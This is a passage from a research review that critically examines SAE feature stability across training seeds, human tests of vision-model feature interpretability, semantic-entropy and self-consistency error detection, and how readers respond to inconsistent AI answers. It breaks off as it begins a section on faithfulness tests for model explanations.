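Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat consistency across runs as an essential test of an SAE. Their most practical reason is that naming thousands of features takes a great deal of work, which has to be redone if the next run finds different ones. They also argue that inconsistent features make results hard to reproduce, and that a feature found in several runs is less likely to be an accident of one run. This matters most when the SAE was trained on private data that outsiders cannot check.

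They measure consistency by the average similarity of matched features:

$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\bigl|\cos(a_i,\,a'_{\pi(i)})\bigr|$$

Here $F$ is the number of features, $a_i$ is a feature's direction in one run, and $a'_{\pi(i)}$ is the direction matched to it one-to-one in the other run. If three features have similarities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, the score is 0.78.

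Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 160M reached an average consistency of about 0.80. This does not contradict the 42% that Paulo and Belrose reported for the same model, because the methods differed. Song and colleagues averaged instead of applying a threshold, ignored the encoder directions, trained SAEs with half as many features on a different part of the model, and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency.

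They also give a mathematical reason to expect consistency. If no two different combinations of at most $k$ features produce the same activations, and two SAEs perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of data using $k$ features at a time, then the two SAEs must have the same features, apart from order and scale. Real SAEs do not meet these conditions exactly. The TopK SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment reproduced only about 89% of the variation in GPT-2's activations.

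For people who use feature descriptions, the most relevant evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who generated separate descriptions for the two features in a matched pair and had a GPT model rate how similar they were in meaning, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.71. Each average came from only 20 pairs, but the large difference suggests that a matched feature's description often remains suitable in a new run. It does not show that the description helps anyone, since two vague descriptions can also agree.

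Paulo and Belrose take the opposing view, that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations but not the only one, so two runs can find different features and both be right. An experiment on artificial data by Song and colleagues gives this view some support. They trained SAEs with 160 features on data with 80 true ones. The learned features matched the true ones well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched those of other runs at only 0.77, because the SAEs had room for several versions of the same feature and did not always learn the same ones.

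Song and colleagues reply that stability makes a useful division more useful, and that work on a model's larger mechanisms needs a dependable vocabulary. They accept that single runs are valuable for exploration and that perfect agreement on real data is difficult. The disagreement is partly about purpose. A researcher who studies one SAE and never retrains it can understand its features whether or not another run would find them. But if she claims that the language model has no feature for a certain topic, another run could find one.

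Closely matched features from different runs may still have different effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed features from two image models and compared the effect of each removal with that of removing the feature's match from another run. The two effects were close for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. In the worst case, the effects were not close for 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder directions both had similarities above 0.7. Li could not tell whether features kept their names across seeds because the available labels for objects in the images covered too few features.

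### Training for stability

Researchers can make SAEs more stable across training runs, but they disagree about which types are more stable to begin with. Paulo and Belrose found that older SAEs, which are trained with a penalty on active features, were more stable than TopK SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues found the reverse, apparently because the older type had many rarely active features that lowered its average stability. Stability also depends on the number of active features, $k$. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that about 64% of features were stable with $k=64$, 56% with $k=128$ and almost none with $k=256$.

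In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. They therefore tried pooling the features of several runs, removing near-duplicates and building a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE rebuilt the activations about as well as an ordinary one. Its mean detection score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for the ordinary SAE, but its scores on two other benchmarks were slightly lower. The researchers published no margin of error for this comparison, so the gain in detection could be noise.

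In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) penalized large weights when training SAEs on a small Pythia model. They also tested steering by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations as it generated text. Another language model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the text moved towards the feature's topic.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
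|---|---|---|
| Features still in use | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Of these, shared across three seeds | Under 2% | About 35% |
| Sampled features with a valid description | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Successful steering attempts | 6.3% | 13.0% |

Stability rose more than tenfold, but the average score of the feature descriptions hardly changed. This score measures how well a language model can use a description to predict a feature's activations, and it serves here as a substitute for human comprehension. If anything, the comparison favours the stable SAE, because it leaves out the 115 sampled features that had no valid description.

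The shared percentage rose mostly because fewer features were in use. The table implies that the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, while the number in use fell by 90%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect, but did not test, that the penalty mainly finds a suitable dictionary size and that a smaller SAE without it might learn similar features.

None of these attempts to improve stability included a test of whether people understood the resulting features better.

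### Detection scores and human readers

Before comparing detection scores with human judgments, it helps to know how consistent the scores are. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They calculated what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A share of 1 would mean that each feature always got the same score, and a share near 0 would mean that the scores were mostly noise.

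Detection was the most reliable of the four kinds of score the researchers tested. Rewording a description had little effect, with shares of 0.82 and 0.93 for the two language models. But when they drew a new random set of texts in which the feature was active, the shares fell to 0.18 and 0.07. The overlap between the ten best features on one draw and the ten best on another was little or no higher than chance.

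Average scores were much steadier, so the noise does not undermine comparisons between thousands of stable and unstable features. But the score of any one feature is unreliable, including the scores of the unshared features that Paulo and Belrose picked out for their high scores. The noise could also make the link between a feature's stability and how well its description works look weaker than it is.

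A scorer can also do well without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features. The rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked" reached an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct the positions of the marks, so the rule's exact accuracy is uncertain. The detection tests that Gerasimov and colleagues used have no marks, so they avoid this shortcut. Chen recommends giving the scorer another feature's description as a check, because a score that stays high with the wrong description does not measure how good the right one is.

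Few studies have compared language models with human raters on SAE features. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) had human annotators and GPT-4o rate the interpretability of 100 features, and most of their ratings differed by less than two points. Two points is a loose standard, because average ratings differed by only about 0.3 across the sparsity settings the paper compared. The annotators also gave opinions instead of making predictions.

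The best comparison comes from a second paper by Paulo and Belrose, who also measured the overlap between seeds. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) adapts the word intrusion test used for topic models. Participants see five short texts, with no written description of the feature, and have to find the one that does not activate it. Highlighted tokens show where the feature is active in the other four texts, and the intruder has random highlights.

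The researchers served as the human participants and found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on each feature correlated with theirs at 0.84, though the features were generally easier for them than for the model. This is encouraging for using language models in place of human participants, but the researchers know far more about SAE features than most readers. In a smaller check with two of the researchers, the model's correlation was 0.86 with one and 0.69 with the other.

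The result also does not directly validate detection scores, because the task does not involve a description. A person may spot the odd text out by noticing a pattern and still be misled by a poor description of that pattern. Paulo and Belrose report lower agreement between people and models for earlier detection-style scores, where people and models had not done exactly the same task. They trained only one SAE for each of four layers, so their human results cannot be compared with how often the features recur across seeds.

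## People predicting where visual features activate

The evidence from human tests is better for vision models than for language models, because a heatmap can show anyone where in a photograph a feature is active. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested people on SAE features from six vision models and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. They mainly asked which kinds of model have understandable features, and whether features are easier to understand in models that resemble humans. They also retrained each SAE with a new seed and counted how many features recurred. This appears to be the only study that has measured seed stability and human performance on the same features.

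### Clicking on a feature

In each trial, participants saw an explanation of one feature: a synthetic image generated to activate the feature strongly, nine photographs that also activated it strongly, and nine heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. For example, if the heatmaps all highlighted the bulging eyes of stingrays, a participant should look for similar eyes in the new photograph.

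Predicting where a visual feature activates is forward simulation of a single feature. It tests whether people know where the feature is active, but not whether they know how it affects the model's decisions.

The score compares the click with a heatmap of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked pixel's, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

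$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The hottest pixel scores 1, and a pixel with the mean value scores 0.5, which the study defines as chance. If the mean is higher than 70% of the pixel values, a click at the 94th percentile scores 0.9 and one at the 35th scores 0.25.

By the formula, random clicks average $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.40 in this example. Colin and colleagues claimed in the first version of the paper that random clicks average 0.5, but this is true only when $p_\mu = 0.5$. A heatmap with one small hot area usually has a high $p_\mu$, so random clicks score lower on concentrated features than on diffuse ones.

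People could also do well by clicking on the main object every time. The instructions warned that a feature might not relate to the main object, but the study had no group that clicked without seeing explanations, so it cannot show how well this strategy would work.

### Supervised and foundation models

Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were supervised, which means they were trained on labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on large datasets for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

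Colin and colleagues tested SAE features instead of individual neurons. (SAE features scored higher than neurons in blind ratings in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025).) They chose 559 varied ImageNet photographs and, for each model, tested the three features that mattered most to its classification of each photograph.

In a second experiment, participants described features in their own words. An image-and-text model scored how well each description matched the images, and a language model scored the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The paper calls the first score "plausibility", but this score does not measure how convincing an explanation seems.

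| Model | Median location score (%) | Match with images | Agreement between people | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on location and on both scores for descriptions. The advantage of supervised models in general is less certain. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B still came first, but ViT-S fell below CLIP and DINOv3. The study may also have favored the supervised models, because it selected features by their importance for predicting ImageNet labels, the kind of task such models usually train on.

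People were most confident about DINOv2, the model whose features they located worst and described least consistently. Their sense of understanding was a poor guide to their performance, as it was with the heatmaps in Baer and colleagues' experiment.

### Locality and similarity to human judgements

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the models that went with higher scores. One was locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, they measured it as

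$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, $H$ is 1 if only one is active, 0.59 if two are equally active, and 0 if all four are.

They also compared the models with human judgements of similarity. In a typical test, people see three images and pick the odd one out, and the model scores a point if the same image is the odd one out in its representation. Coarse-grained tests use images from different categories, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, while fine-grained tests use images that differ in small visual details.

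| Property of the model | Correlation with location score | With match | With agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse-grained similarity to humans | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fine-grained similarity to humans | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at outlining objects | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |

Only the correlations in the first two rows are significant. Six models are too few to establish Colin and colleagues' conclusion that task performance is largely unrelated to interpretability. With so few, a correlation of −0.48 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.93 to 0.54, so more accurate models might well have much less understandable features.

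The positive results are also fragile. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre) labels its correlations as rank correlations, but the scores it lists reproduce the published values only as ordinary correlations. The rank correlation between coarse-grained similarity and location scores is 0.77, which is not significant with six models. Using the other heatmap method to score the clicks also lowers the ordinary correlation to about 0.77. The paper reports 33 correlations, and only the one between locality and the match with images would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

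Locality is the better supported of the two properties. Guessing scores worse on concentrated features, so the scoring rule does not favour them. Locality was also associated with better descriptions, and the description task did not involve clicking. But Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the two properties may vary together across models, so the study cannot separate their effects.

### Training a model to match human judgements

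*Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 119 people did the clicking task with features from DINOv2, DINOv3 and a modified DINOv2. Other researchers had trained the modified version further on human judgements of similarity to make it resemble humans more closely.

| Model | Fine-grained similarity to humans | Median location score | Accuracy on ImageNet |
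|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 71.2% | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.1% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 with human judgements | 95.5% | 86.8% | 77.0% |

People located the retrained model's features significantly better than those of DINOv2 or DINOv3. The medians for DINOv2 and DINOv3 were seven points apart, but the difference was not significant. The analysis allowed for differences between participants and between images. The main tests in the larger study instead treat every click as independent, which can make differences between models look more certain than they are.

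The retraining used fine-grained judgements, the type that did not predict location scores across the six models. The apparent conflict arises partly because those models varied little in fine-grained similarity, from 83.5% to 87.8%. Adding the retrained model as a seventh changes the correlation between fine-grained similarity and location scores from −0.41 to 0.37.

Locality could also reconcile the two results. The retrained model's features looked more localised and depended less on the rest of the scene, which may be why people found them easier to predict, rather than because the model judged similarity as humans do. The retraining may also have raised coarse-grained similarity, but the study did not measure it. Researchers could test this by training another copy of DINOv2 to have equally localised features without using human judgements.

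The improvement came with a drop of seven percentage points in accuracy, and the features looked simpler. A simpler feature may be easier to find because it captures less of what the original model learned.

### Scale and robustness

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports an earlier and much larger experiment, which found that bigger models were no easier to understand. Participants saw images that activated a single unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The experiment collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed quality checks.

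When shown real photographs as explanations, people predicted correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models. They predicted the units of GoogLeNet, which is almost a decade old and has 6.8 million parameters, at least as well as those of a modern model with 89 million. Units were no more understandable in models trained on 400 million images instead of about one million, or in models whose decisions were more like people's.

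Zimmermann and colleagues compared a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with a version trained for robustness, a form of stability in which tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image are less likely to change the model's answer. With synthetic images as explanations, people predicted the robust model's units significantly better than the ordinary model's. But a program creates these images by repeatedly adjusting pixels to increase a unit's activity, and in a less robust model, meaningless noise can produce that increase. Robustness may therefore have improved the images without making the units themselves more understandable. Real photographs were still much more helpful, and with them most differences between the nine models tested were not significant.

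The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units. Participants chose between two photographs from the extremes of each unit's activity, and accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme ones. Participants could also answer by elimination. When Colin and colleagues repeated the task with uninformative images in place of those that activated the unit strongly, people still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. This gap of about six points is larger than the original gap between those two models (83% and 80%), so differences in how easily people could use elimination could have hidden real differences between the nine models.

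Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether units with more concentrated activity were easier to understand, and found no reliable relationship. This conflicts with the strong effect of locality in the later study, but Zimmermann and colleagues compared individual units instead of averages for whole models. Their participants also chose between images, so they did not have to know where in an image a unit was active. Researchers would need to compare individual SAE features within each model to find out which difference matters.

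### Features that recurred with a new seed

In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin and colleagues suggest that features "appear more stable and easier to interpret" when a model's coarse-grained judgements match people's. They did not measure stability in that paper, and the retrained SAEs in the larger study do not support that part of the claim. CLIP had the highest coarse-grained similarity to humans but the smallest share of stable features.

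To measure that share, Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE on each vision model. They counted a feature as stable if its cosine similarity with any feature in the second SAE was above 0.5.

| Model | Stable features | Location score, all features | Location score, stable features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.7% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B | 80.4% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| SigLIP | 76.6% | 71.4% | 74.3% |
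| ViT-S | 64.6% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| DINOv3 | 50.7% | 79.6% | 79.1% |
| CLIP | 50.1% | 79.7% | 76.4% |

DINOv2 had the most stable features and the lowest location score. Across the six models, stability and location score correlate at −0.31, which is far from significant.

The last two columns can be compared within each model. In four of the six models, leaving out the unstable features lowered the median. Since the median for all features must lie between the medians for stable and unstable ones, people located the unstable features at least as well as the stable ones in those four models. In ViT-B and SigLIP, they located the stable features better.

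These changes are at most 3.3 points, but they understate the differences between the two groups because stable features usually make up most of the total. If medians behaved like averages and the tested features were typical of the whole SAE, stable features would be about 12 points ahead in SigLIP and about 7 behind in DINOv2. The study gives no margins of error for these changes, so some may be noise, but there is no sign of a consistent benefit from stability.

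The definition of stability is also loose. Its threshold of 0.5 is well below the usual 0.7, and one extra run cannot show whether a feature recurs nearly always or only half the time. The comparison was adequate for Colin and colleagues' purpose, which was only to check that unstable features had not distorted their ranking of the models.

A shared starting point can also inflate stability, as it may have done in Gemma Scope. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) trained ordinary SAEs on DINOv2 and measured the mismatch between runs (lower is more stable). The mismatch fell from 0.433 to 0.068 when the runs started from the same set of points instead of random ones.

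### Using the clicks to test stability

Most of the data for a direct test already exist. Colin and colleagues have location scores for nearly 6,000 features and each feature's similarity to its closest match in a second SAE. They could correlate the scores with the similarities within each model, adjusting for locality and for how often each feature is active. Each feature has about 1.5 clicks (all analysed responses minus the written descriptions), so individual scores are noisy, but with 1,000 features a correlation of about 0.06 would be statistically significant. Training more SAEs would also let them estimate each feature's probability of reappearing, the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used. In the first version of the larger study, the researchers promised to release the responses once the paper was accepted.

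Researchers could also use the clicks to test whether people's knowledge of a feature survives retraining, by scoring each click against a heatmap of the matching feature from the second SAE. If people still did well, what they had learned about the first feature would also apply to its match. They might do badly even if the two features had the same direction, because the features may be active in different parts of an image. To check his method, Li shuffled the part of an SAE that determines when each feature is active and left all the directions unchanged. Every feature still had a perfect match by direction, but removing the match never had nearly the same effect as removing the original.

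Zimmermann and colleagues' responses are public and would suit a test of stability in the vision model itself. They cover 767 units, with about 30 people per unit for each type of explanation, so the scores for individual units are much more precise. Researchers could retrain ResNet-50 with several new seeds, find the most similar unit in each run by correlating activity across many images, and check whether people had predicted the activity of recurring units more accurately. With only 84 units from one model, a correlation would have to reach about 0.21 to be significant, so it would be better to retrain several of the nine models.

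## Readers shown several answers to the same question

Most people who use a language model see only its answers, not its features. For them, stability means whether the model would give the same answer if they asked again. It may not, because language models usually choose each word partly at random, with a setting called the temperature controlling how random the choice is. Readers can't tell from a single answer how stable it is, so stability can affect them directly only if they see several answers or a summary of how well the answers agree.

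### Pairwise agreement and semantic entropy

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Nine answers name the United Kingdom, which is correct, and one names Germany. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of answers that match:

$$A=\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers and $n_c$ is the number in group $c$. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and the nine matching answers form 36 of them, so the agreement is 36/45 = 0.8.

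Semantic entropy uses the share $p_c$ of answers in each group:

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

In the example, this is $-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1\approx 0.33$ nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. Some versions weight each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of counting each answer equally.

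The word "semantic" refers to grouping the answers by meaning. In an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" go in the same group. Usually a second language model compares the answers and groups two together if each implies the other. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that without this step, different wordings of one correct answer would make a reliable model look uncertain. Long answers are harder to group because they make many claims, so *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) takes one claim at a time and sorts 25 answers by whether they support it, contradict it or do neither.

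If nine answers named Germany and one named the United Kingdom, the agreement would still be 0.8 and the entropy 0.33. Neither number depends on which answer is right or whether a reader understands it.

### What agreement predicts

Agreement can still be useful for finding correct answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency decoding, in which a model works through a problem many times and the most common final answer is chosen. They expected correct lines of reasoning to reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones. With 40 attempts per problem, the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large model of the time, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on a test of common sense.

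Voting favours whichever answer the model is most likely to give. A majority of nine independent answers to a yes-or-no question is right 73% of the time if each answer is right 60% of the time, but only 27% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Voting therefore improves overall accuracy only if the model's most likely answer is right on enough questions. The smallest model that Wang and colleagues tested scored zero on puzzles about letters, with or without voting.

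Semantic entropy can also flag answers that are probably wrong, a use that Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post from their research group, OATML, explains that "hallucination" had become a label for almost any kind of error. Their method targets confabulations, arbitrary errors that tend to change when someone asks again. In a University of Oxford press release (2024), Farquhar warned, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

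### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how serious this gap is in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if a model's default answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They then tested how well semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 again meaning guessing. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors.

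The low scores follow almost automatically from the definition, because an error that never varies has zero entropy and so looks at least as certain as any right answer. The more informative finding is that self-consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models, while other errors did. If this continues, resampling will reveal a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

The errors were often specific to one model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues used this to improve detection by adding evidence from a second model's internal activations. Agreement between different models may therefore be a better sign of accuracy than a model's agreement with itself.

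Two studies from 2026 found the same weakness, though neither selected errors that the model repeated every time. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that two small models had given a probability of at least 95%. Self-consistency scored only 0.535 and 0.516 at separating right answers from wrong ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Wrong answers had a slightly higher semantic entropy on average (0.115 against 0.060), but the detection score was only 0.58. Readers are probably also least likely to notice these errors, because many of them share the misconception.

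Agreement scores also depend on the sampling temperature. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found more errors with low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, so an agreement score of 0.8 means little unless the temperature is also reported.

### People who read one, two or three passages

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how seeing disagreement between answers affects readers. They first collected 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers to TruthfulQA questions and identified five ways the answers differed, from contradictory main answers to mere rewording, which was the most common. The experiment used these two extremes.

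Lee and colleagues recruited 252 people online and asked them the question about Nobel laureates. Only about 20% of people in a pilot had known or guessed the answer. Participants then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant called "Infomigo". Each passage was at most 180 words long and named either the United Kingdom or Germany, with matching details about universities and research. The researchers had adapted the passages from ChatGPT's answers so that they differed only in the country and the wording.

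There were 14 groups of 18 people, one for every possible sequence of correct and incorrect passages. Of these people, 108 read a single passage or passages that agreed, and 144 read passages that disagreed. Everyone then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale.

Lee and colleagues report that inconsistency lowered perceived capacity and raised comprehension. The table gives the estimated effects from their regressions.

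| Outcome | Effect of inconsistency | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived capacity of the AI | −0.16 | −0.23 to −0.09 |
| Comprehension, all three questions | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.20 |
| Question 1: the main answer | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| Question 2: a detail that matched each passage's main answer | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.29 |
| Question 3: a detail that was the same in every passage | Not significant | Not given |

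The paper describes these effects as fractions of a standard deviation, but with 252 people, the confidence intervals should then be more than three times as wide as those reported. The figures are probably fractions of the full scale. If so, inconsistency raised comprehension by about 13 percentage points, or 0.4 of a question, and lowered perceived capacity by about one point out of seven.

### How strong the comprehension result is

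The drop in perceived capacity is convincing because it appears in both the plain averages and the regressions, whether readers saw two passages or three. The gain in comprehension is less certain.

People who read inconsistent passages had similar average comprehension scores to people who read consistent ones. A gain from inconsistency appeared only in a regression that also included separate indicators for whether 33%, 50%, 66% or 100% of the passages were correct. But passages were inconsistent exactly when 33%, 50% or 66% were correct, so the inconsistency indicator is the sum of those three indicators, and the regression cannot separate its effect from theirs. The positive estimate may mean only that people who saw at least one correct passage did better than people who saw none.

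The plain averages are a fairer comparison in one respect, because on average half of the passages were correct in both groups. But three quarters of the people with inconsistent passages read three of them, compared with a third of the other group. The extra reading could have hidden a benefit.

The first question also measured more than whether people understood the text. Lee and colleagues evidently marked it against the true answer, since scores rose steeply with the share of correct passages. Someone who read one passage that wrongly gave the answer as Germany, and so answered "Germany", had understood it but got no credit. The third question tested careful reading most directly, and inconsistency had no significant effect on its scores.

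Lee and colleagues also resampled their data to simulate AI models that were right between 50% and 98% of the time. Two passages led to better comprehension than one at every accuracy level, and the advantage grew as the model became more accurate. But accurate models rarely produce passages that disagree. If each passage is independently right 98% of the time, only about 4% of pairs conflict, so much of the benefit may have come from reading the same information twice in different words.

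Comparing two groups within the study would avoid most of these problems. Of the people who read two passages, 36 saw a pair that agreed and 36 saw a pair that disagreed, and half of the passages in each group were correct. But with groups this small, a difference would need to be about two thirds of a standard deviation to have an 80% chance of being detected.

### Why disagreement might prompt closer reading

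Lee and colleagues explain their result with the theory of desirable difficulties, which is that people learn more from material that is challenging but manageable. A contradiction gives readers a reason to go back and compare the passages. One participant wrote that "the differences forced me to stop and consider the information". Others relied on what they already believed, or chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent.

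Disagreement also made people less willing to adopt the AI's answer. The table shows how many people switched to the AI's answer, among those whose first answer differed from the one in most of the passages.

| Own first answer | AI's majority answer | Switched when passages agreed | Switched when one of three disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 36 of 38 | 27 of 38 |
| Right | Wrong | 18 of 19 | 11 of 16 |

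Seeing a dissenting passage helped some people keep a correct answer but stopped others from giving up a wrong one. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. Lee and colleagues suggest showing one answer when the AI's accuracy is above about 90% and two when it is lower.

Inconsistency had no significant effect on comprehension among people who read three passages, and in the simulations three passages led to worse comprehension than one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra reading overloaded people, who may have skimmed. Many readers also chose the answer that most of the passages gave. This works like self-consistency decoding with only three samples, and it fails on the same errors.

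All of this comes from one question with short factual passages. Lee and colleagues expect that even two passages with mathematical or logical reasoning might overload readers.

### Contradictions in other experiments

Two later studies found that people rely less on inconsistent answers, though neither tested comprehension separately. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult two-choice questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. When Theta was wrong but its supporting details were consistent, people agreed with it 83.3% of the time. When the details contradicted each other or the answer, agreement fell to 69.7%, so more people answered correctly.

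The researchers found the contradictions in 3 of the 12 wrong answers that came with details, rather than varying them deliberately, so the difference could be partly due to those three questions. The contradictions also revealed the right answer. One response claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs, so a reader could find the right answer by comparing the numbers. People who saw a wrong answer with no supporting details were right about 27% of the time, so contradictory details may have been little better than no details.

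In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants relied less on inconsistent responses from a model called Theta than on consistent ones. The difference was larger among those who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines. How much readers benefit from seeing a model contradict itself may therefore depend on what they already believe about it.

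Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions using ChatGPT, with the option to ask again. One participant was working out whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded when ChatGPT changed the car's date from 2008 to 2006. The participant noticed, checked the facts over three more rounds and reached the right answer. But when ChatGPT repeated an answer, some participants said the repetition made them more confident. If a model repeats the same wrong answer, asking again would therefore tend to make a reader more confident in it.

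## Language models' explanations of their own answers

People can also ask a language model to explain its answer in ordinary words. In a chain-of-thought explanation, the model works through the question step by step before answering. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer. The model generates both in the same way as any other text, so an explanation may agree with the model's other answers or contradict them. Researchers have often used this agreement as a test of faithfulness. Agreement may not help people predict the model's behavior, and few studies have tested with people whether it does.

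### Faithfulness tests that measure self-consistency

Most of these tests change the question or the reasoning and check whether the model's answer responds as it should. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) ran several of them on the same 11 language models in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. The table shows four of the tests, on a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

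| What the researcher does | The model passes if | LLaMA 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts words into the question | Its answer stays the same, or its explanation mentions the words | 65% | 58% |
| Suggests an answer | Its answer stays the same, or its explanation mentions the suggestion | 1% | 100% |
| Adds a mistake to the chain of thought | Its final answer changes | 58% | 0% |
| Rewords the start of the chain of thought | Its final answer stays the same | 47% | 100% |

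Each score comes from 100 examples, so chance could move it by about 10 points either way. The scores for LLaMA 2 differ by far more than that, so the tests cannot all measure the same property, though one of them might still measure faithfulness.

GPT-2, a small, old model, hardly changed its answers in response to suggestions or changes in its chain of thought. It therefore passed the tests that require a constant answer and failed the one that requires a change. Its accuracy on the task was 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

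Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of the tests measures faithfulness, because none examines how the model reached its answer. The answer and the explanation could come from different processes inside the model and still agree. They consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

Consistency between runs may not be necessary for faithfulness. Suppose a bank's language model refuses an applicant because of her debt in one run and because of her time in her job in the next, and each refusal letter correctly reports the reason for that run's decision. Both explanations are faithful, although the model is inconsistent. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is not definitive evidence of faithfulness, because a model's answers and explanations can vary between runs on identical input. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated existing faithfulness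 tests three times on seven models, the results varied considerably because the models wrote different explanations each time.

### CC-SHAP

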